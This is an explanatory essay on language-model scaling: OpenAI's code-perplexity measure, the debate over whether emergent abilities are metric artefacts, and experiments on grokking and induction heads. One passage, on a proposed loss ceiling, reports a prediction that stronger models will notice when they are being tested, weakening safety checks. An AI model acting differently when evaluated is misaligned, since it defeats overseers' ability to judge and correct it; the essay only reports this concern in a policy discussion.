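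Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year. After the company switched to a base model at about 0.76, the models began solving one problem after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pre-training research as early as 2027, because that field has often overlooked simple ideas for years.

Progress along the curve was very uneven. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which scored about the same as the later GPT-5.5. Loss began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3 and kept falling through GPT-6.2 to an unreleased OpenAI model. Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term investment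 in research and compute and less to automation, though AI systems have contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

A forecaster who fitted an asymptote to OpenAI's main models in late 2025, excluding GPT-4.5 as an outlier, would have seen a nearly flat line and estimated a floor only a little below 0.91. That estimate would have been consistent with 2024 press reports that pre-training was slowing down. Within a year, OpenAI had a model at 0.76. If the measurements are sound, the flat stretch resulted from what the company was doing in those years and had little to do with the entropy of code.

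Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as support for his argument from the year before, but he would still like to see the losses plotted against training compute rather than dates. Without the compute figures, people outside OpenAI can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better methods, so they can't use the chart to test a scaling law.

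### Possible distortions in the figures

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. The small sample is a bigger problem for the claim that the scores track general intelligence than for comparisons between models. One company's code may be unrepresentative even of other code, but the models are all tested on the same code, so a strange file affects every score.

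The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could also have distorted the curve. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart does not correct for this. Suppose one tokenizer divides a file into 300 tokens and another divides it into 250 longer ones. A model using the first tokenizer with a loss of 0.80 per token has a total loss of 240. A model using the second tokenizer that predicts the file equally well has the same total loss, but its loss per token is 0.96, which makes it look worse.

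GPT-4o's tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large as GPT-4's, which tends to make tokens longer. Without a correction for this change, the newer models would have looked worse than they were, which could have hidden some progress during the flat years. The change could not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

Loss on code may also be a poor guide to a model's general abilities. Pachocki concedes that it is for GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of their training data, and the same could be true to a lesser degree of later models. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as something developers adjust to get better results. Raising that share would probably lower the loss on code, even if the model became no better at history or law. Some of the fall in 2026 could have come from this effect, and losses on ordinary prose would help to show how much.

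### Microsoft's result on the same test

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, replied with a log-perplexity of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model, Don't Worry About the Vase reports. Microsoft tested the model on the same code with OpenAI's permission. Suleyman put the result in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the results are directly comparable.

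Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) apparently describes the same model, which it calls MAI-Base-2. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion for each token, and Microsoft pre-trained it in 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, the run took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That gives one rough point for the chart Raschka wants. The result also shows that a second developer can get well below GPT-4's loss on this test, which makes it harder to attribute the low scores to a peculiarity of OpenAI's training data.

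Other companies cannot easily make the same comparison, because they lack access to OpenAI's code and divide text differently. Taylor and McCoy warn in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that perplexity differs systematically between tokenizers. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides a model's total loss on a file by the file's length. In the tokenizer example, both models would score 0.35 bits per byte. Companies would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

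### Small gains near the floor

Pachocki lists an "unknown floor" among the weaknesses of his measure. He does not expect any model to reach a loss of zero, and he does not know the inherent entropy of OpenAI's code. As models approach the floor, he expects that progress in perplexity will appear slower but that "smaller gains on perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in model intelligence".

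This is partly arithmetic, because the importance of a given fall in loss depends on how far the loss was from the floor. That distance is what the model still had to learn. The next table compares the fall from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's next window, under two invented floors.

| | Floor at 0.30 | Floor at 0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance at 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Distance at 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
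| Share of the distance removed | 15% | 44% |
| Extra compute needed, if halving the distance takes 50 times as much | about 2.5 times | about 25 times |

The factor of 50 comes from the Chinchilla replication, which used different text and older methods, so the last row is only an illustration. The same fall in loss could take modestly more compute or far more, depending on where the floor is, which nobody knows. With better training methods, it could also take much less compute in either case.

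Closing 44% of the distance need not produce a leap in ability, so the claim about intelligence needs a further argument. The best one is that some tokens matter much more than others. Most tokens in a long mathematical text are routine, but a few can be predicted only by someone who has solved the problem. If one token in a thousand is of this kind, and a model raises the probability it gives the correct token from 1% to 90%, the average loss falls by only 0.0045. Once a model has learned the routine patterns, these difficult tokens could account for much of the remaining distance.

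They might also make up very little of it. The remaining loss could consist mainly of arbitrary choices, such as what a programmer named a variable, and a model could lower it by learning the habits of particular programmers. The average does not distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers could investigate using separate losses for different kinds of token, but OpenAI released only averages. Pachocki also gives no unit for intelligence, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against his prediction of larger leaps.

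### Abilities that the loss does not capture

The link between loss and ability in OpenAI's record is a correlation across a few models. Mowshowitz asks how much of it reflects everything about AI improving at once. Later models had both better base training and more reinforcement learning, and either could explain much of the mathematical results. Controlled comparisons, such as Du and colleagues' study of loss thresholds for abilities, can separate these influences better than one company's history.

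OpenAI made large gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 with almost no change in loss. It developed models that reason at length before answering, and Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of its progress came from work done after pre-training. Pachocki agrees that chain of thought greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity, but he thinks later training draws out abilities that pre-training has already created. Even if he is right, a base model's loss does not show how much there is to draw out, so a plateau in loss would not mean that capability had stopped improving.

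A low loss does not guarantee true answers either. Researchers at Google DeepMind made this point in response to the proposal, according to the business news site PYMNTS. If most documents repeat a mistake, a model lowers its loss by predicting it.

An older objection is that loss does not predict which abilities will appear. A comment in a discussion titled *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* quotes the view that GPT-3's impact "had nothing whatsoever to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank", a standard collection of test text. AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly complained about the new figures that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss. Pachocki agrees that the thresholds were not clear in advance. He expects new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 because abilities have followed earlier falls, but he does not know what they will be and suspects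 OpenAI may not yet be testing for them.

### A proposed limit on loss

Pachocki wants developers to use loss, along with other measurements, to set a deliberate ceiling. They would agree not to train past a certain value until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, and would then set the next limit. He expects models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range to be more aware of when someone is testing them, which would make current safety checks less reliable. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone uses them.

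An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in a personal capacity for limiting loss rather than compute, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given result. He was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure. A developer could also stay within a limit on loss while making its models much more capable through reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz thinks the measure misses at least half the picture for this reason, but he still urges Anthropic and Google to publish their figures. By 30 November, Microsoft was the only other developer he reported as having published its figures. He thinks securities rules may prevent Anthropic, which had recently sold shares to the public, from publishing its own before 14 December. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki has not proposed a value for the first limit or a date for adopting it.

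## Abilities that appear suddenly on benchmarks, and the dispute over metrics

Developers can often forecast a model's loss before they train it, but they can't tell from that forecast which tasks the model will be able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes this combination as paradoxical. On some tasks, every small model in a family scores no better than guessing, but a larger one does well. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps come from sudden changes in the models or from the way people score the answers.

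### Scores that stay at chance and then rise

Many of the examples come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks assembled in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) combined BIG-bench scores with other published results for five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They counted an ability as emergent if models scored about as well as random guessing below some scale and much better above it. The table shows the models on either side of the jump in four cases.

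| Task | Family | Last model near chance | First model well above it | Increase in compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short arithmetic problems | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion parameters, 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 13 billion, 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.9 times |
| Short arithmetic problems | LaMDA | 29 billion, 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 69 billion, 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 5 times |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | Gopher | 7.1 billion, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 280 billion, 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 43 times |
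| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion, 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 540 billion, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 9 times |

The gaps in size between models make some of these jumps hard to interpret. There was no Gopher model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so exam scores could have climbed gradually across that range. GPT-3's arithmetic is better evidence of a sudden change, because the compute only doubled across the jump.

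The scale at which an ability appears also depends on the task and the training. GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters but needed 175 billion for four and five digits. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, which were bigger and used more compute, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may explain this. They also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand and found no clear trend in which kinds were most often emergent. Arithmetic and mathematics, which had supplied some of the first examples, had a fairly low share of emergent tasks.

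The most relevant case for a possible ceiling is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance when its prompt contained one solved example. GPT-3's developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or its training on next-token prediction, and proposed training a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. PaLM kept GPT-3's basic design and beat chance with about eight times the compute, so GPT-3's failure was at least partly due to insufficient scale.

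### How marking can produce a jump

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University proposed a different explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the models may be improving steadily while the metric, the rule that turns answers into a score, makes the improvement look sudden.

Suppose a correct answer has five tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right, will then average p^5. The score is about 0.03 when p is 0.5, 0.33 when p is 0.8, and 0.77 when p is 0.95. The second increase in p is half as large as the first, but it adds more than 0.4 to the score, compared with 0.30 for the first.

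Scaling laws give a reason to expect p to rise steadily. If the loss per token is ℓ, a typical probability for the right token is e^(−ℓ), so exact-match accuracy on an answer of L tokens is about e^(−Lℓ). The next table shows this for an invented family of models whose loss halves at each step up in size.

| Loss per token | Chance of getting a token right | Average wrong tokens out of five | Exact match on five tokens |
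| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 1.8% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.2 | 78% |

The number of wrong tokens falls from the start, but exact match is close to zero for the first two models. The smallest model answers about one question in 3,000 correctly, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100. Exact match rises later when answers are longer, which fits GPT-3's later success with longer sums.

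Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that the tokens of a real answer are not independent, which affects what the formula can explain. In Bai and colleagues' multiplication experiment, the two-layer network got about 81% of its digits right. If its errors had been independent, it would have got about 0.81^8, or 19%, of eight-digit products completely right. It got only 1%, because its mistakes were concentrated in the middle digits. A model can therefore have a fairly high average accuracy per token while being unable to do one step at all, and when it learns that step, the improvement may be sudden under any metric.

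### Testing the metric explanation

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first tested four models from the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. On longer answers, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased, which agreed with earlier reports. They then rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, and found steady improvement instead. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. Four models are too few to establish the shape of a curve, but the results show that the smaller models had some ability at these tasks despite their earlier scores of zero.

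The Stanford group had no access to most of the other models, so they analysed published BIG-bench results instead. The emergent abilities on Wei's hand-made list appeared under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option, and nothing otherwise. If abilities emerged because of changes inside the models, they should have shown up under other reasonable metrics too.

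The 92% would be more persuasive alongside the share of all BIG-bench results that use these two metrics. If nearly every task used one of them, nearly every jump would appear under them whatever its cause. The researchers ran a more direct test on LaMDA, whose outputs were available. They took multiple-choice tasks on which its scores had jumped, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the ideal probability (1 for the right option and 0 for the rest).

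An early version of the paper also suggests that a few of the jumps could be luck, because there are so many combinations of task, metric and model family. About 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families make some 88,000 combinations, though the paper's own figure is about a million.

In the last test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted the share of pictures whose error was below a chosen threshold, an ability seemed to appear abruptly. They got similar results by requiring networks to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language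 model.

The early version suggested that metrics were probably "wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but it explicitly did not claim that language models cannot have them. It concluded that the abilities reported so far might well be a mirage.

### Objections to the metric explanation

Jason Wei, the lead researcher on the 2022 paper, replied on his website in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some jumps become smooth under a more lenient metric, but points out that exact match often measures what people want. If someone asks for 15 + 23, an answer of 37 is closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but it is still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Someone relying on a model for arithmetic could find one generation useless and the next dependable, even if edit distance had improved smoothly between them.

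Wei thought smoothness would matter more if it allowed forecasts. His team had found that on six BIG-bench tasks the loss on the correct answer improved even among models whose scores were near chance, so both sides agreed that small models could be improving without their scores showing it. But Wei and his colleagues still could not predict when the scores would rise. Researchers can look for a metric that makes a curve smooth once they have the large model's results, but to make a forecast they have to choose the metric and work out the future score while only the small models exist. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do this for exact match or multiple choice.

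He also denies that changing the metric always removes the jump. On a task that involves transcribing words to or from the phonetic alphabet, the loss curve itself bends sharply. Wei and colleagues had rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit and found that performance still rose suddenly on all three. But such metrics can themselves change abruptly, which weakens this evidence. In simulations by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, one of them, ROUGE-L-Sum, fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only from 0.05 to 0.10.

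Some results are harder to attribute to the scoring method. Chain-of-thought prompting gave LaMDA no advantage on mathematics problems until about 10^23 FLOP, and Wei notes that small models do worse with it than when they answer directly. On a few other tasks, scores fall as models grow and then rise sharply. Because p^5 always rises with p, it can exaggerate an improvement but cannot turn one into a decline, so the simple formula does not explain the reversal on exact-match tasks like these. Multiple-choice scores are different because they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options.

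### Thresholds in the loss

A year after the Stanford paper, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps as loss fell rather than as model size grew. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them at regular intervals on 12 benchmarks. They also trained 28 smaller models. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

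On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam set C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematics word problems), every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed. Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format probably does not explain the delay, because scores on another benchmark, with a similar format but easier questions about a supplied text, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the difference is due to how hard the questions are.

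They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2 and then rose. The Brier score did improve earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not an improvement in knowledge. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% gets a Brier score of

0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

A model that puts all its confidence in one of four options at random has an average Brier score of 1.5. It can improve that to 0.75 without learning any answers, by spreading its confidence evenly. On MMLU and C-Eval, the models' Brier scores were no better than 0.75 until the loss crossed the threshold. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement in the Stanford test could have come from lower confidence, in which case the smooth curve would have hidden the point at which LaMDA began to learn the answers.

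Du and colleagues propose a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Their version gives a precise form to one kind of ceiling. Suppose that an ability appears only when the loss falls below η. With the amount of training data fixed, the loss of a model with N parameters is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the level it approaches as the model grows. The ability then requires

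N ≥ N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

The closer η is to L∞, the larger the model has to be. With the exponent of 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, an ability whose threshold is 0.1 above L∞ needs 7.7 times as many parameters as one whose threshold is 0.2 above it. If η is at or below L∞, no number of parameters will be enough, though more data could make the ability attainable by lowering L∞. No increase in parameters or data would produce an ability whose threshold is below the loss floor. Nobody can list such abilities, because the floor is unknown and researchers have found thresholds only for abilities that models already have.

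The 2.2 figure applies only to this mixture of text and tokenizer. Du and colleagues used the continuous metrics only on the two sets of exam questions, so the evidence for a threshold on the word problems comes only from exact match. They caution that larger models are not guaranteed to reach new tipping points.

More recent reviews treat the metric critique as a partial explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, accepts that the critique explains some reported jumps, but cites Du's work among several studies that have found sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the losses on individual examples, or inside a network during a single training run. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

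### Wrong options and multiple-choice scores

In 2023 the Stanford group described performance under the Brier score as smooth and predictable. In 2024 three of its members, working with a larger team, found that using the Brier score did not make scores on individual questions easy to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), they tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and traced each question from the model's raw probabilities to the final score.

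In one study, researchers first measured the probability that a model gives the correct answer out of everything it might write. For about 90% of the questions in a difficult science set, the logarithm of this probability correlated strongly with training compute. The share fell to 40% when they compared the correct answer with only the other options offered, as a multiple-choice test does. Accuracy followed compute even less closely.

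The cause was the probability that models give to the wrong options. If a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4, it will answer correctly when the other three have 0.2 each, but wrongly when one of them has 0.6. An invented two-option question, "What is the capital of Australia?", shows what can happen as models grow.

| Model | Probability of Canberra | Probability of Sydney | Canberra's share of the two | Brier score | Answer |
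| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0.01 | 0.005 | 67% | 0.22 | Right |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.20 | 33% | 0.89 | Wrong |
| Large | 0.40 | 0.30 | 57% | 0.37 | Right |

The probability of the correct answer rises throughout, but accuracy falls and then recovers. The Brier score also gets worse and then better, because it too depends on how the probability of the correct answer compares with that of Sydney. A rise in the probability of a tempting wrong option could therefore cause a temporary decline on a multiple-choice test, the kind of decline Wei thought no change of metric would smooth away.

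Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together. Wei's team had seen a hint of this in 2022 on three multiple-choice tasks, where the average log-probabilities of both kinds of option rose until a certain scale, at which they separated and accuracy rose sharply. This makes accuracy hard to forecast, because models that give the right answer the same probability can differ by many orders of magnitude in the probability they give the wrong ones. These differences do not cancel out over a whole test, since moving probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change how a question is marked. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, but they do not know whether such forecasts would be accurate.

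### Competing definitions of emergence

Some of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. Wei's formal definition requires only that smaller models lack an ability and larger ones have it, so an ability that improves gradually until it becomes useful could qualify. The Stanford group disputed a stronger claim, that outputs change sharply and unpredictably as models grow. Both could be right, because performance can improve smoothly under some metric even when the ability is new to the larger models.

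*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats emergence as relative to a particular sequence of models, a distribution of test data and a metric. GPT-3's arithmetic is emergent under one metric but not another, so there is no single answer to whether arithmetic itself is emergent. The text distinguishes jumps caused by thresholds in the metric from jumps caused by a new mechanism forming inside the network. It also allows for transitions like those in physics, which are perfectly sharp only in an idealised infinite system and are steep but continuous in any real one.

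Wei and colleagues took their general idea of emergence from the physicist Philip Anderson, who wrote in 1972 that changes in quantity can become changes in kind. *Emergence* (2025), a survey that runs from physics to sociology, credits them with making talk of a "phase transition" in language models concrete and rigorous. That seems too generous. Physicists can usually explain what changes when water freezes and predict the temperature at which it will, but Wei and colleagues admitted that they had few compelling explanations for the jumps and could not predict them.

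Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue for a stricter meaning of emergence, taken from complexity science. There, a system has an emergent property when a much simpler description, with new and fewer variables, can replace the detailed one. Temperature and pressure, for example, let an engineer predict how a gas will behave without tracking its molecules. To meet this standard, researchers would have to show more than a jump in a test score. They would have to show that the network had organised itself around a compact set of internal quantities that explain what it does. A network that had slowly developed a general procedure for multiplying might therefore qualify without any jump, while one that had memorised thousands of products would not, even if its score had risen suddenly from 0 to 100%. Researchers can test for this directly by experimenting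 on the internal workings of small networks.

One advantage of the strict meaning for a forecaster is that a general procedure, unlike a list of memorised answers, may keep working on problems longer than any in the training data.

### Sudden changes, surprises and apparent limits

Sharpness and unpredictability are separate properties, though much of the dispute treats them as one. Someone who knew how the loss on five-token answers fell with scale, and knew that the errors were independent, could calculate the steep part of the exact-match curve before training the models. Gradual changes can also surprise people. For example, the probability that models give to Sydney as the capital of Australia might rise slowly over several generations, and few people would track it until scores fell.

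The metric critique is strongest against the claim that abilities appear suddenly. It shows that some improvements researchers had thought sudden were gradual, and that small models could do a little of what they had seemed unable to do. It helps much less in predicting new abilities. Wei's objection that a smooth curve found afterwards is not a forecast has largely held up, and the 2024 work on multiple-choice benchmarks helps explain why forecasting is hard even when the underlying probabilities change smoothly with scale.

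A flat benchmark score does not show that an ability is out of reach, whichever side of the dispute is right. A score of zero may conceal steady progress if the metric critique is right about a task. If Du and colleagues are right instead, even the probability of the correct answer can stay flat for a long time before it begins to rise. In 2022 Wei and colleagues listed dozens of BIG-bench tasks on which no model beat chance, including problems in chess and challenging mathematics. By 2026 OpenAI was reporting that its models had solved open problems in mathematics.

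Wei and colleagues also thought that some abilities might never emerge, particularly on tasks unlike those in the training data, and that others might emerge but level off below the standard people need. The choice of metric can hide where an ability levels off. If a model's chance of getting each token right stopped improving at 0.9, exact-match accuracy would level off at 59% for five-token answers and about 0.5% for fifty-token ones. Someone who tested only the long answers would conclude that the ability had never appeared, even though the model was getting nine in ten tokens right.

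## How abilities form inside networks: controlled experiments

A benchmark score measures whether a model's answers are right, so it cannot show whether anything inside the model changed suddenly. Small networks are easier to investigate because researchers can train them with little compute, save copies throughout training and analyze the finished network's components. In a few cases, they have worked out exactly what method a network learned and traced how that method formed.

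### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers return to 0 after 96, so 90 + 10 is 3. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained them on part of the table and kept the rest for testing.

In the best-known run, a network trained on half the entries in a division table. Within 1,000 steps (adjustments of the weights), it got nearly all of those right. On the other half, it improved very little until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly everything right. The researchers named this late jump "grokking". Anyone who had stopped the run at 50,000 steps would have had good reason to think the network could only memorise.

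The delay was longer when the network had less training data. On a task of combining permutations, when the network had 25–30% of the table, each 1% of the data that the researchers removed increased the typical training time by 40–50%. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes they tried. The networks failed on a few tables, such as the one for x³ + xy² + y, where they memorised the training entries but did not learn to predict the others, even with 95% of the table to train on. But those runs stopped at 100,000 steps, a tenth of what the division run had needed, so they don't show that the formula is unlearnable.

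### The method behind the jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs.

The network adds by rotation. On a clock face with 113 hours, turning the hand by 50 hours and then by another 80 takes it once around and leaves it at 17, which is 50 + 80 modulo 113. The network does the equivalent with trigonometry. It converts the inputs a and b into sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and combines them using the identity

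cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and the matching one for sines. It then gives every possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer scores highest.

With a single frequency k, the right answer would score only slightly higher than the nearest wrong one (1 versus 0.998). The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the scores. A wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one of these frequencies usually scores much lower at the others. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies from the network's output, its performance fell to chance. Deleting everything else improved its performance, reducing its loss by 70%.

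Once the researchers knew the frequencies, they could measure how much the network's performance depended on them at each saved stage of training.

| Passes through the data | Performance on unseen pairs | Inside the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1,400 | Poor | Memorised answers form |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still poor | The trigonometric method forms and gradually takes over on the training pairs |
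| 9,400 to 14,000 | Rises suddenly | Weight decay removes the memorised answers |

The jump therefore came after the network had learned the method. Its test performance was flat for 8,000 passes, but during that time the loss it would have had using only the five frequencies was falling.

This is strong evidence that gradual changes can lie behind a sudden jump, but Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come. Their measures depend on frequencies they found in the finished network.

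Networks can learn arithmetic without the long delay. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data the gap between training and test performance disappeared, although both still improved sharply. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) eliminated grokking on arithmetic and produced it on images, language and molecules. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it outside neural networks, in linear regression, in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*. The causes of grokking are less clear. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained never grokked without weight decay or something similar, but the million-step division run used no weight decay.

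Knowing how one network does addition is also only a limited guide to how others do it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that different training settings produced different mechanisms for the same addition task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the internal measure that best tracks grokking differs between addition and multiplication. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar periodic features in a very different kind of network that generates images.

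Multiplication in small networks took longer to understand. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), published more than four years after the first paper on grokking, argues that these networks turn multiplication into addition using logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. Earlier analyses had suggested a different and much messier method because researchers were using a mathematical tool suited to addition.

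### Hidden progress

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a problem that gives a learner almost no feedback. In one version, the network receives 50 random bits and has to determine whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. It has to learn from examples which of the 19,600 possible sets of three is the right one. A rule that uses two of the right bits and one wrong one is correct exactly half the time, which is no better than guessing.

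Many kinds of network learned to solve such problems. Their error usually stayed around 50% for most of the training and then fell quickly to zero. None of a million runs succeeded almost immediately, as some would have if the networks had been searching blindly until they happened on a solution. The time a network took also depended mainly on its initial random weights and much less on which examples it then received.

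According to the researchers, each training step changes the weights on the three relevant bits slightly differently from the rest. The difference is at first too small to affect the answers, but it accumulates. Barak and colleagues proved that this happens in some simplified networks. In one idealised design, almost all the training time passes before the error falls below 49%. In their experiments, the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting point grew steadily while the error stayed flat. Researchers can calculate this distance during training without knowing the solution. However, the theory behind it covers only this problem, and in a large model weights move for many reasons at once.

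Parities also show that the training method can impose a ceiling. With noisy examples, gradient-based training needs a number of computational steps that grows roughly as n^k for k relevant bits out of n. Among 50 bits, there are 19,600 possible sets of three relevant bits, but about 10 billion possible sets of ten. A modest network could represent the ten-bit rule, but ordinary training might take impossibly long to find it. If the examples contain no errors, however, a standard method for solving linear equations finds the relevant bits quickly.

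### Induction heads

Researchers have traced how a simple copying ability forms in language models. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which retrieve information from earlier positions in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied pairs of heads that work together to continue a repeated sequence (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

Suppose a story introduces a character called Zorb Quill and later repeats the word "Zorb". A head in an early layer has already attached to each token a record of the token before it, so "Quill" is marked as following "Zorb". At the second "Zorb", a head in a later layer uses that record to locate "Quill" and raises its probability as the next token. This later head is called an induction head. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training.

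The researchers examined 34 transformers throughout training. To measure how well a model used its context, they compared its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it was roughly 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. It was about the same in large and small models. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the overall loss curve has a visible bump there. Few abilities change the overall loss so visibly; learning arithmetic, for example, would hardly affect an average over all text.

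One-layer transformers never made this improvement, because the mechanism needs one head to use the output of another. When Olsson and colleagues made a fairly small change to the architecture that let a single head match on the preceding token, one-layer models did improve, and deeper models improved earlier. The one-layer models' ceiling had therefore come from their architecture. In small attention-only models, switching off the induction heads also eliminated almost all of the benefit from longer context.

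The evidence for large models is weaker. The researchers had no such switching-off experiments for their largest models and only about 15 snapshots of each training run. Other mechanisms might have formed in the same period and contributed to the improvement. The researchers describe their case as "preliminary and indirect" when they argue that induction heads account for most learning from context.

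### Many small steps in one smooth curve

Smooth scaling laws and sudden abilities could both be real if most abilities form in steps too small to see in the overall loss. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a language model learns separate pieces, such as a fact or a way of adding, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently used pieces first. If the share of predictions that need the kth piece is proportional to k^−(α+1), then once the model has learned n pieces, its loss exceeds the floor by an amount roughly proportional to n^−α, which is a scaling law.

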